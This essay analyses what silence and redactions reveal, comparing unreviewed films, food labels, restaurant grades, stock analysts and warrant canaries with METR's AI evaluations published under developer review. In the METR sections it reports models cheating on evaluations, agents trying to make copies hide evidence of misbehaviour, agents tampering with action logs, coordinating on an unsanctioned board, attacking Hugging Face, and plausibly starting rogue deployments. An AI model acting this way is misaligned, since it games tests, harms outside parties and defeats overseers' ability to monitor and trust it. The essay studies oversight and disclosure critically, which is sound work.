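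If audiences were fully sceptical, studios would gain nothing by withholding a film from critics, and would withhold only the very worst. *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013), a follow-up study, covers all 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American theatres between 2000 and 2009. Studios withheld 163 of them. On Metacritic, which averages critics' scores on a scale from 0 to 100, the withheld films averaged 30, compared with 47 for the whole sample, and none scored above 67. A missing review was therefore a bad sign, but many of the withheld films were only mediocre.

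The withheld films also earned more than other films after Brown and colleagues adjusted for critics' scores, viewers' ratings, the number of theatres, budget, advertising, stars, genre and release date. The 2012 article puts the gain in American box-office revenue at 10% to 30%. The 2013 article splits the decade in two because studios began withholding far more films in 2006. The figures below cover the 1,303 films with complete data, and quality is a percentile, so 50 is an average film.

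| | 2000–2005 | 2006–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Films | 778 | 525 |
| Share withheld from critics | 6% | 18% |
| Estimated gain in opening-weekend revenue | 6% (could be chance) | 35% |
| Actual average quality of withheld films | 13 | 24 |
| Quality that audiences seemed to expect | 25 | 50 |

The last row comes from a model of how many steps of the unraveling argument people work through. A filmgoer who takes no steps assumes an unreviewed film is average and expects a score of 50. One who takes one step realises that studios would then hide every film below average, and expects 25. One who takes two steps expects about 17. Ticket sales fit an average of 1.6 steps in the first period and zero in the second.

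For 2000–2005, an expected quality of 25 lies about a third of the way from the true quality to 50. In the terms of the laboratory game, audiences put a weight of about 0.32 on treating silence as meaningless, close to the 0.4 found in the laboratory. However, the standard error on the estimate of 1.6 steps is almost 10, so the true figure is very uncertain. The model also fits the data only slightly better than one with fully sceptical audiences. Its main advantage is that it predicts the correct direction of the effect, whereas the sceptical model predicts that withheld films would lose 7.5% to 10% of their revenue.

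Studios choose which films to withhold from critics, so the simple comparison could mislead. Brown and colleagues therefore matched withheld films with films that had seemed equally likely to be withheld but were shown to critics. The revenue gain rose to between 35% and 55%, but it disappeared when they repeated the matching for 2000–2005 alone. They warn that the results don't prove that withholding caused the extra revenue, and that an acclaimed film would probably gain nothing from being withheld.

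If audiences are naive, the gain should also vanish wherever they can already read the reviews. The earlier draft tested this on 856 films released up to mid-2006. It found a gain of about 15% at the American box office but none in Britain, Mexico or American video rentals, where films usually arrive after the American reviews. It also found no further gain after the opening weekend, after allowing for how well that weekend went. These results fit the prediction, but the standard errors were about 9 percentage points for the American box office and about 10 for rentals, so the difference between the two could easily be chance. The 2013 article, which covers more films, says only that the gain was less pronounced abroad.

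I find the viewers' own ratings more persuasive.

Viewers on the film website IMDb rated withheld films about half a point lower, out of ten, than comparable films that critics had seen in advance, which may have been because they had bought tickets expecting something better. Critics might mark down withheld films in revenge for being shut out, making the films look worse than they were. But the gain from withholding is about the same size when quality is measured by viewers' ratings instead of critics' scores.

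Hiding reviews can help a film only if reviews influence ticket sales. *Regression Discontinuity RT*, by grantbw4, cites a 2021 study of 1,239 films by Nishijima, Rodrigues and Souza, which found no jump in revenue at the 60% score where the review site Rotten Tomatoes changes a film's label from "Rotten" to "Fresh". This is some evidence that reviews don't influence sales, but films just above and just below 60% have nearly the same reviews, so the study tests the effect of the label rather than the reviews. A studio whose film would score 30% may still have reason to hide its reviews.

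Over the decade, filmgoers seem to have become more trusting while studios learned to hide more. This is odd, because Jin and colleagues' players learned to distrust silence when they saw the true number after each round, and filmgoers get similar feedback within two hours. Brown and colleagues speculate that new young filmgoers keep replacing those who have learned. Another possible reason is that a disappointed viewer learns the film was bad without noticing that the reviews were missing.

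A developer that holds a finished evaluation report is in much the same position as the studio. But the studio's advantage is short-lived, because critics can buy tickets on Friday and publish by Monday. Outsiders can query an AI model once it is on sale, but they may still lack the access needed to repeat the evaluation, so naive readers could stay misled for much longer.

The film studies also measure only what people infer from a studio's silence, not from a critic's. Unlike a critic who hasn't seen a film and so has nothing to report, an AI evaluator may have finished its work but be unable to discuss it.

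Studios can also delay reviews without blocking them. In *Does the timing of reviews predict whether a film is any good?*, Follows tracked 175,902 reviews of 10,766 films released between 2000 and 2025. Scores clustered in the low 70s for reviews published months before release and in the low 60s for those published in the final days before release. Film festivals explain part of this gap, since they tend to choose better films and critics review them there. A late review is therefore weak evidence of a bad film on its own. Lateness could be even weaker evidence of a problem in an AI evaluation, because the evaluator may simply have got access late.

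### Food labels and hygiene grades

Salad dressing is a cleaner test of what buyers had assumed, because US law eventually forced every maker to disclose nutrition information. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, combined label information with supermarket scanner data from before and after nutrition labels became compulsory. While labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one and most fattier dressings didn't. This is partly what unraveling predicts, but the unlabelled dressings still varied widely in fat content, so shoppers couldn't tell from a missing label whether a dressing was fairly high or very high in fat.

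Sales of the fattiest salad dressings fell significantly once they had to carry labels. This suggests that shoppers had not already assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles, because if they had, they would have learned nothing new from the label. Compulsory labels may also have made people think more about fat in general, which could explain some of the fall.

Any laboratory can buy a bottle of salad dressing and measure its fat in grams. AI evaluators have no equally settled unit for measuring danger, so if a law required developers to publish their evaluation results, people could more easily disagree about what the results meant.

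In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) studied a scheme that began in Maricopa County, Arizona, in October 2011 and gave restaurants a choice that AI developers rarely face. Before each unannounced inspection, the inspector asked the manager whether she wanted a letter grade from A to D. If she agreed, the county posted the grade online, whatever it was. If she declined, the website said "not participating", although anyone could still click through to the list of violations and work out the grade.

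Restaurant managers agreed to take part before only 58% of about 65,000 routine inspections. Restaurants with an A were the most likely to agree, followed by those with a B, but 49% of the restaurants that declined would have received an A. *When less is more* (American Economic Association, 2018) reports that 60% of the top A restaurants took part, compared with 67% of weaker A restaurants.

Bederson and colleagues attribute this mainly to the kind of modesty that Harbaugh and To described. A-grade restaurants with better customer reviews on Yelp were indeed less likely to take part. Some restaurants may also have declined because the manager was out when the inspector came, or because it was easier to stick with the default of not taking part.

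These figures allow a rough estimate of what a diner should have inferred from "not participating". If between 60% and 67% of A restaurants took part, then between 52% and 63% of all inspections would have earned an A. Among restaurants that declined, the share was 49%, so a diner who assumed that such a restaurant was not an A would have been wrong about half the time. As evidence that a restaurant was not an A, silence therefore had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 to 1.8.

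Restaurants that took part also received a printed card and, after seeing their grade, could decide whether to display it. A research assistant checked 26 restaurants in one neighbourhood and found that 21 had taken part and seven displayed the card. All seven had an A. None of the six with a B or C displayed theirs, though the county had posted those grades online. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a promise to publish, made before the test, reveals results that owners would otherwise hide.

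For AI, the "not participating" label is the most useful part of the scheme, because it tells the public that someone declined.

Even when grades are public, it matters where people see them. *Digitizing Disclosure* (Dai and Luca, 2018) found that showing San Francisco restaurants' hygiene scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. An evaluation in an appendix may likewise have little effect until someone puts its conclusion where customers choose a product. Disclosure can also change the product. Jin and Leslie concluded that grade cards led Los Angeles restaurants to improve their hygiene.

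### Stock analysts and access to management

Stock analysts at brokerages publish earnings forecasts and advice on whether to buy or sell a company's shares. They value conversations with the company's managers, who can refuse to talk to an analyst who tells clients to sell. Analysts may therefore have more to lose from a negative opinion than film critics, who can still buy a ticket to a studio's next film after panning the last one.

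An analyst who fears losing access to a company over a negative rating can stop covering it instead. McNichols and O'Brien (1997), in *Self-Selection and Analyst Coverage*, found that analysts rated companies they had just taken on more favourably than those they already covered, and rated those they were about to drop less favourably. The published ratings were therefore more favourable than analysts' opinions as a whole, even if every rating was sincere. Fear of losing access is only one possible reason for dropping a company. A brokerage also earns less from advice to avoid a stock, since most clients have none to sell.

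Readers of AI evaluations should therefore notice which evaluators have stopped publishing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator regularly reports on a developer's systems but drops out before 30% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. Its absence is three times as likely when a system is dangerous as when it is safe, which raises a 10% risk to 25%. Analysts usually decide for themselves whether to drop a company, because they can keep covering it from public accounts. An AI evaluator can't test an unreleased system without the developer's consent, so outsiders may not know which side ended the relationship. If the developer ended it because of earlier criticism, the absence is better evidence of the developer's tolerance for criticism than of the new system's risk.

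Managers can also favour friendly analysts without cutting anyone off. Mayew (2008), in *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls*, found that analysts who rated a company more favourably were more likely to ask a question on its calls. Favouritism is a natural explanation, though these analysts may also try harder to get a turn. Researchers can count who spoke from the call transcripts, but no comparable record shows which AI evaluators asked for access and didn't get it.

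Since October 2000, an American rule called Regulation Fair Disclosure has barred companies from giving important information privately to selected analysts. Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, reasoned that if managers had been telling more to analysts who issued more favourable ratings, those analysts should have become better forecasters. These analysts did become more accurate relative to their rivals before the rule, but Chen and Matsumoto found no such advantage after it. Other things changed in the same years, including the end of the technology boom, so the rule may not fully explain the difference.

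The friendly analysts were better informed as well as more flattering, so investors had reason to discount their advice to buy while taking their earnings forecasts seriously. Readers could similarly give more weight to the specific findings of an evaluator with deep access than to its overall verdict. The legal remedy is harder to apply to AI, because a company can announce its earnings to everyone at once, while a developer can't safely publish every security weakness it shows an evaluator.

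Gu and Wu (2003), in *Earnings Skewness and Analyst Forecast Bias*, argue that honest analysts can look biased when companies occasionally suffer very large losses. Suppose a company earns $10 million in four years out of five and loses $40 million in the fifth. Its average profit is zero, but an analyst who always forecasts $10 million is exactly right 80% of the time. Her forecasts are too high on average even though she isn't trying to please anyone.

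An AI evaluator could fall into the same pattern, since a system that could cause a disaster will usually not cause one. But investors can check an analyst's forecasts against actual earnings every quarter, so a bad year soon shows up in her record. Suppose one evaluator puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100 for each new system, and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. Ten systems in a row would pass without a catastrophe about 90% of the time if the first is right, and 99% if the second is. A decade of annual releases could therefore give readers little reason to prefer one evaluator over the other.

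## What AI evaluators have published under company review

METR often explains the limits on what it can publish, whereas restaurants that decline a hygiene grade don't have to say why and stock analysts rarely tell clients which criticisms they left out. Several METR reports come with a note on what the developer could block and what changed before publication, and METR has sometimes admitted to leaving out criticism. These details are usually in footnotes, but they let a reader judge the reports with less guesswork than the worked examples needed.

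### OpenAI's right to block conclusions

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI reviewed each report before publication. METR said at the top of the GPT-5.6 Sol report that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text.

According to a footnote, METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the reviewers would look for confidential material and leave METR's conclusions about risk alone. METR said that it did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, and that it could freely publish anything that depended only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal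 oversight". METR had attached an almost identical note to the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report seven months earlier.

None of these reports is a hard test of the informal understanding. METR concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk, incremental improvement, and that GPT-5.6 Sol would not allow fully automated AI research. A developer that respects its evaluators would approve both conclusions, and so would a developer that blocks every alarming one, so their publication gives no evidence of which kind OpenAI is. A reader would learn much more if OpenAI approved a conclusion that threatened a product launch.

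The GPT-5.6 Sol report contains some unflattering details. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A communications department concerned only with the company's image would have wanted these details removed, so their publication is some evidence that OpenAI kept to the understanding.

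METR's account of the incidents is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR used them to reassure readers. It argued that if OpenAI's monitoring was catching open misbehaviour, and OpenAI was reporting it, the company would probably catch something worse too. This reasoning is sensible, but it depends on how much OpenAI noticed and chose to share.

About two weeks later, AI agents at OpenAI, some running on GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked Hugging Face. The agents had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. The METR and Redwood report on the attack, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), relays OpenAI's later account that agents had been using such boards in training since May. METR's June report doesn't mention them. OpenAI may not have noticed the boards by then, or it may have known about them and not told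 METR. METR may also have known and been unable to publish the fact, though that would be hard to reconcile with its statement that the review had changed none of its takeaways. An outsider can't confidently choose between these explanations. Still, the episode shows how an evaluator can sincerely praise a company's monitoring without knowing an important fact about it.

### What OpenAI's review removed from the GPT-5 report

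"No change to our conclusions" leaves a reader wondering what did change. For the GPT-5 report there is an answer, because Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed the redactions in a comment on the forum LessWrong. According to Sato, METR removed:

- further details and specific wording from an "assurance checklist",
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning,
- some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August.

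He added that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. The list is more useful than a general assurance because it is easier to disprove. If someone later leaked a deleted paragraph about a dangerous ability, Sato's list would be plainly false, whereas METR could defend a general assurance by arguing about whether the paragraph had been "important".

METR relied on the checklist, a set of questions to the developer about things an outside tester can't easily see, such as whether training gave the model a reason to hide its abilities. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading.

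The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report shows more of what such a checklist contains, because METR published a summary of OpenAI's answers. OpenAI stated, for example, that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results and that it had shared any technique known to "drastically" improve the model's performance. For METR's forecast of future abilities, the public learns only that OpenAI provided confidential information related to the assumptions. METR had not verified these answers and assumed they were true.

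An invented example shows how much can depend on such answers. Suppose the risk is 2% if all of a developer's assurances are true and 20% if one of them is false, and there is a one-in-ten chance that one is false. The total risk is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

More than half of that comes from the possibility that an assurance the evaluator has not checked is false. To examine this weakest part of the argument, a reader would want the developer's exact words. The word "drastically" might not cover a technique that improved performance by a third. METR considers its summary accurate, so this is a reason to keep some doubt, but it doesn't suggest that OpenAI misled anyone.

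OpenAI also controlled the timing. METR received an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November and the final one on 7 November. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally rerun the evaluations. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November and published on 19 November. This schedule left little time to find problems or to argue about whether to publish them.

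Readers can test some claims in a reviewed report themselves. METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes and, in a deliberately pessimistic forecast, expected OpenAI's models to reach at most about 13 hours by April 2026. That month, Lee (2026) wrote in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was half its 12-hour estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, or about 6 hours. That was within the forecast, although the margins of error were wide. OpenAI's approval matters less for a claim like this, because METR could measure GPT-5.2 itself once the model was public.

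An approval right also affects which reports get published. METR lists no evaluation report for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, though it published time horizons for the first three. There is no sign that OpenAI blocked a report on any of them. METR has limited staff and had never promised to evaluate every model. But a reader could not tell from the list whether OpenAI had blocked a report.

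### Four companies and a silent exit

In early 2026 METR tried a different arrangement, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wanted to know whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to shut down.

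The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR needed their approval to include non-public information. METR also showed them a draft a week before publication, as a courtesy. It made minor edits in response, for accuracy or to add information. Formally, this gave METR more independence than it had in the OpenAI evaluations.

The weak point was that a company could withdraw for any reason, without the public ever learning it had taken part, until it approved some of its non-public information for the report. METR wrote a private report for each company before asking for that approval, so a company could apparently read METR's findings about itself before deciding whether to withdraw. Whether the public learned of a company's participation could therefore depend on what METR found. Companies lost this option before they saw the draft of the public report, so they couldn't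 use it because they disliked METR's final wording.

This example uses invented numbers to show the effect of such an exit. Among 1,000 developers, METR would find seriously weak controls at 200. Thirty percent of developers start the pilot, whether or not their controls are weak. Half of the participants with weak controls then leave, while 5% of the others leave for unrelated reasons, such as a change of management.

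| | Weak controls | Other developers | Share with weak controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never started | 140 | 560 | 20% |
| Started and left silently | 30 | 12 | 71% |
| Stayed, so the report names them | 30 | 228 | 12% |
| All developers the report doesn't name | 170 | 572 | 23% |

If exits were public, a departure would be alarming, because 71% of the developers that leave have weak controls. When exits are silent, readers can't distinguish the 42 developers that leave from the 700 that never took part. They can tell only that the report doesn't name a company, which should raise their estimate of the chance that the company has weak controls from 20% to 23%, hardly enough to act on.

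Developers that could be suspected of silently leaving the pilot might prefer to be ruled out. METR says on its website that it has partnered with Amazon and the four participants to pilot frontier risk assessments, but Amazon isn't in the report. Because companies could leave the pilot silently, a suspicious reader could conclude that Amazon did. The website doesn't support that conclusion, since METR's description could cover other work and nothing shows that Amazon ever joined this pilot.

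The exit also makes the companies that stayed look better than the full group that started. In the example, 20% of the developers that start have weak controls, but only 12% of those in the published report do. If METR described the industry based on the published group, the description would be too optimistic, even if everything it said about each company was correct. The real report covers four companies, so a single silent departure could have made a large difference. Its conclusions are best read as applying to the four companies it names.

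Staying proves less about a company than the table suggests, because METR made it fairly comfortable to stay. It let companies redact or anonymise their information, and it tried not to invite safety comparisons between them. A company with poor results may not mind a report that criticises four companies together. If that means only 10 of the 60 developers with weak controls leave, instead of 30, then 50 of the 278 that remain have weak controls. That is 18%, barely below the 20% at the start.

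METR wrote that its reliance on strong working relationships with companies affected the pilot's design, including the offer of a silent exit. One possible defence of a silent exit is that more companies will take part if they can leave quietly, and the example partly supports this. If a public exit halved participation but stopped companies that joined from keeping their results out of the report, METR would report on 30 weak developers and 120 others. That is as many weak developers as under the silent exit, and 108 fewer others. Readers would know less about the industry overall, but they could trust that nobody had removed the worst cases. That advantage would shrink if a public exit deterred weak developers in particular.

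Like the gpt-oss review, the report includes a redaction statement. METR wrote that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. In a footnote, METR conceded that "important" was a subjective judgment. It noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it had a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. The companies removed a number of interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and the report didn't mark where. So when METR offers little evidence for a claim in this report, a reader can't tell whether METR had little evidence or a company removed it.

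METR also admitted that it had sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. METR described this as a result of its need for good relations with companies and mentioned no similar rule for flattering claims, though most careful writers would drop a shaky and marginal claim anyway. If METR started with five minor compliments and five minor complaints about a company, all equally shaky, and dropped three of the complaints, a reader would count five compliments and two complaints and think the company was doing well. Readers therefore have good reason to ignore such a tally. The statement gives no reason to doubt the main conclusion, because a claim that mattered to that conclusion would not fit METR's description of what it left out.

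### Changes of tone in the Hugging Face report

METR was in a more awkward position when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. The company that had invited it in had just suffered a very public failure, and METR had to describe that failure in detail.

OpenAI first offered the investigators two days on its premises, from 29 to 31 July 2026. It invited them back on 5 August, and again on 15 August after they pointed out gaps in their data. For the first two visits, they worked from about 285 records of what individual agents had done and thought. On the third, OpenAI gave them an overlapping set of 1,196 records. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

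OpenAI had agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Wijk and colleagues mark some of the redactions. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. The public version paraphrases some of the rest, using curly brackets to distinguish the paraphrases from the agents' own words. The redaction statement at the top is worded nearly the same as the one in the Frontier Risk Report.

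Besides redactions, OpenAI's comments led the investigators to make corrections and to edit the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. In a footnote, the investigators wrote that while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, they were aware that they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future. They acknowledged that this influenced their judgment calls, but stood by their substantive claims.

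Two months earlier, METR had stated that OpenAI's review of the GPT-5.6 Sol report changed no conclusions and no tone. It would be easy to read the August footnote as a reason to doubt the June one, but it works better the other way round. If METR printed "no change to tone" on every report as a matter of routine, the sentence would be worthless. Because METR disclosed a change when there was one, its earlier denial becomes more believable. Suppose, to put invented numbers on it, that a reader thinks there is an even chance that any given review altered the tone. METR always prints the denial when it is true, and in one case in ten when it isn't, perhaps because it misjudges a small edit. After reading the denial, the reader should put the chance of a change at

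0.1 ÷ (1 + 0.1) ≈ 9%

The redaction statement also varies between reports. In a later report on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR could still publish the uncomfortable conclusion that AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, but the redaction kept the public from checking the reasoning. Readers of that report have to rely much more on METR's judgment than readers of the Hugging Face report do.

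The facts in the Hugging Face report deserve a good deal of trust. The evaluator depended on OpenAI for access, so it had every incentive to be careful about its claims, and it still published the number of agents that attacked another company and described how agents had tampered with the records of their own actions. The order of those facts and the adjectives around them deserve less trust. OpenAI's comments and the evaluator's fear of losing future invitations would both tend to make the report gentler, so the first draft was probably somewhat harsher. Some of the edits to tone may also have made the report more accurate, because OpenAI's staff knew the systems better than visitors could after a few days. Readers can avoid most of this problem by noting the findings and judging for themselves how serious they are.

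The worry in the footnote is only partly selfish. If a harsh report led every developer to keep investigators out, the public would learn less about the next incident, whoever investigated it. But the same argument would justify softening any report, and it is strongest for the worst incidents, when companies are most tempted to keep outsiders away. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood disclosed the pressure, so readers can at least make some allowance for it.

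The agreed scope seems to have kept more out of the report than the redactions did. On 29 July, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, six of which were similar to questions METR had proposed in an earlier post. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the nature of the test the agents were taking had contributed to their misbehaviour. The parties excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. They also excluded events after 13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents continued to compromise its own systems after that date.

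The report's silence on these subjects therefore doesn't mean that the investigators looked and found nothing. It also differs somewhat from silence under a confidentiality rule agreed before anyone knows the results, because by 29 July OpenAI had been looking into the attack itself and may have known which questions had embarrassing answers. But a narrow scope would have been sensible anyway, because two days was a very short time.

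OpenAI published its own report on the incident, which drew partly on work by the investigators, METR and Redwood. They hadn't seen the report beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their scope, so OpenAI's mention of their involvement doesn't mean they agree with its account.

### Looking for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. On 20 November, METR's list of model evaluation reports included Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, but not Astra. A worried reader might suspect that METR had found something it couldn't publish.

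Absence from one list doesn't show that METR has been silent. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), published the same day, presents METR's evidence on the abilities of public models and includes an appendix on time horizons. METR also keeps a web page for time horizons. If it has measured Astra, the figure could appear in either place without a report of its own, so a reader should check both before drawing any conclusion.

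If the reader finds no time horizon for Astra, the most obvious innocent explanation is that the model is too capable for METR's tests. METR calculates a time horizon by giving a model tasks of many lengths, fitting a curve to its success rate, and finding the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This works only if the model fails a fair number of the long tasks. If it completes most of them, the curve crosses 50% somewhere beyond the longest tasks, where METR has no data.

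METR expanded its set of tasks to 228 in January 2026, but only 31 take a human expert eight hours or more. A month later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, Lee reported. On 8 May, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol even harder to measure. Its time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted its attempts to cheat as failures, 71 hours when METR left them out, and more than 270 hours when METR counted them as successes. METR considered none of these numbers a robust measurement. There is no reason to expect a newer model from the same company to be much easier to measure.

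METR's workload is another possible explanation. An evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks, and METR doesn't promise to cover every model. In early September its time-horizon page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a figure. They come from three developers, so gaps are common and not limited to OpenAI.

A contract is a less likely reason. METR's stated policy is to publish a time horizon once a model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind. It doesn't need OpenAI's approval for results that depend only on public access. It might still need OpenAI's help, because some of its tasks involve cybersecurity and a public model may refuse them. During the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI's automatic cyberattack filters hindered the investigators until the company gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters.

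The innocent explanation, that METR's tests are limited, can account for the lack of a reliable number for Astra, but it doesn't fully explain why there would be no number at all. METR published its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol while telling readers not to rely on them, and it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page on the day it posted the warning about 16 hours. It could publish a number for Astra with a similar warning.

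Even so, the missing time horizon should barely increase a reader's suspicion that METR is withholding bad news. Suppose there is a 2% chance that METR has an alarming finding about a model and can't publish it. Suppose also that the time horizon would be missing in 90% of such cases, and for 60% of all other strong models because of workload or the limits of the tests. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, which raises the 2% to about 3%. Nobody had announced a time horizon for Astra, so its absence is much weaker evidence than the missing favourable report that raised a reader's estimate from 10% to 40%.

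If the innocent explanation is right, METR isn't hiding anything, but the missing figure still isn't good news about the model. Suppose a quarter of new models are too strong for the tests, and METR publishes no figure for 80% of those and 40% of the rest. A missing figure then raises the chance that a model is too strong for the tests from 25% to 40%. That would be useful to know about an obscure model. But Astra is OpenAI's flagship, so most readers will already have assumed that it is near or beyond the limit of the tests, and they learn very little from the missing figure.

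## Warrant canaries and people who could not say they were bound

A missing time horizon tells readers little if nobody promised to publish one. Some internet companies have tried to make their silence more informative with such a promise. Every few months, the company states that it hasn't received a secret government order. If it receives one, it drops the statement and hopes that customers notice. People call the statement a warrant canary, after the birds that miners carried underground because carbon monoxide made the birds ill before the miners.

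### Silence in place of a lie

Most American canaries concern national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand customer data from phone and internet companies. A letter often comes with a gag order that forbids the company to reveal that it received the letter. Wexler (2014), in *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design*, reports that the FBI issued over 15,000 letters seeking information on US persons in 2012. In 2004, Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet provider, brought the first publicly known court challenge to a letter, but he couldn't reveal that he was the challenger until 2010.

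In *What is a warrant canary?*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, explains how a provider under a gag order might still let its customers know that it has received a national security letter. Suppose the provider publishes a report every six months, and its January report includes the sentence "We have received no national security letters." In March a letter arrives with a gag order. The provider can no longer truthfully repeat that sentence, but it also can't write that it has received a letter, so its July report leaves the subject out. Customers who compare the two reports can infer that a letter arrived.

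Timing is essential because a gag order binds the provider only once it arrives. EFF knew of no American law that stops a company from saying which orders it hasn't received.

The legal argument rests on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. For example, a court held that New Hampshire couldn't make its citizens display the motto "Live Free or Die" on their license plates. Courts have sometimes let the government require statements such as health warnings on cigarettes, but they have tended to insist that the statements be true. EFF therefore argues that the government may be able to order a provider to stay silent, but can't order it to keep denying that it has received a letter when it has.

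Wexler thinks judges should apply strict scrutiny if the government tries to make a publisher keep a false canary in place. The government would then have to show a compelling interest and use the narrowest means of protecting it. She points out that the government already lets some companies report national security requests in broad bands, such as 0 to 249, so it could offer a canary publisher the same option instead of demanding a lie. The government could answer that switching to a band would reveal the first order. Wexler also expects that if courts upheld gag orders even under the toughest test for censorship, they would probably allow compelled false canaries too.

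Some security experts expect canaries to fail in court. *Warrant canaries, security theater, and you* quotes Moxie Marlinspike, who created the messaging app Signal, as saying that every lawyer he had spoken to thought the idea wouldn't work. It also quotes Bruce Schneier, a security researcher, who can imagine a secret warrant that forbids the recipient to trigger its canary.

EFF's argument is mostly about whether the government can force a company to publish a lie, but a judge might instead punish the company for taking the statement down. Removing it is a prearranged signal, so it conveys a message even though the company says nothing. EFF advises a company that receives a gag order to first ask a court to rule that it doesn't have to publish false information. It also suggests leaving at least a few months between the period a report covers and its publication to allow time for such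 a case, so customers of a company that follows this advice would learn of an order months late.

### What happened when canaries disappeared

Libraries used warrant canaries in 2002, because the Patriot Act could have forced librarians to reveal what people had borrowed. EFF's list of canaries includes one from a provider called Vilain, which announced that the FBI hadn't visited and told readers to watch for the sign's removal. In 2006 the storage company rsync.net became the first business to publish a canary. It added a digital signature and a recent news headline so readers could check who had written the statement and that it wasn't an old copy.

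Apple brought the method to a much larger audience. In November 2013 it wrote in its first transparency report that it had never received an order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the government used to collect telephone records in bulk. In September 2014 the news site GigaOm noticed that Apple's next two reports lacked the sentence. TechRadar's *Apple may have hinted even it can't escape the Patriot Act* told readers that a missing canary means the company has received a secret order.

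The disappearance of Apple's warrant canary was probably a false alarm. Techdirt's *Did Apple Keep Or Remove Its Warrant Canary Concerning PATRIOT Act Requests?* pointed to a similar sentence in the newer reports, where Apple denied receiving "any orders for bulk data". Wexler thinks a change in Apple's reporting format explains the disappearance. But Apple could have written the new sentence truthfully after receiving a narrow Section 215 order, and Techdirt raised the possibility that the Justice Department had objected to the old wording. The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian concluded that a canary must stay in the same place and keep the same wording.

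Even while Apple's canary was in place, it was less reassuring than it looked. emptywheel's *About Apple's Dead Warrant Canary* notes that, according to leaked slides, Apple had started complying with PRISM, a surveillance program under a different law, in October 2012, a year before it published the canary. Apple could therefore truthfully deny receiving Section 215 orders while handing over customers' data under other secret orders.

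Pinterest gave readers a clearer signal than a missing sentence, because it changed its report in a way that neglect couldn't explain. From 2013 it reported "National Security: 0" every quarter. In 2015 it switched to six-monthly reports and changed the 0 to 0–249, one of the government's approved ranges. A company that had received no requests could have kept reporting 0, so EFF saw a strong implication that Pinterest had received one.

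Reddit dropped its canary from the transparency report it published in March 2016. Many readers took this as a sign that Reddit had received a secret order. EFF noted that searches for "warrant canary" rose roughly tenfold. Reddit may well have received an order, but its readers had no way to confirm it. In EFF's view, anyone interpreting a missing canary had to rely on speculation and circumstantial evidence while gag orders remained in force.

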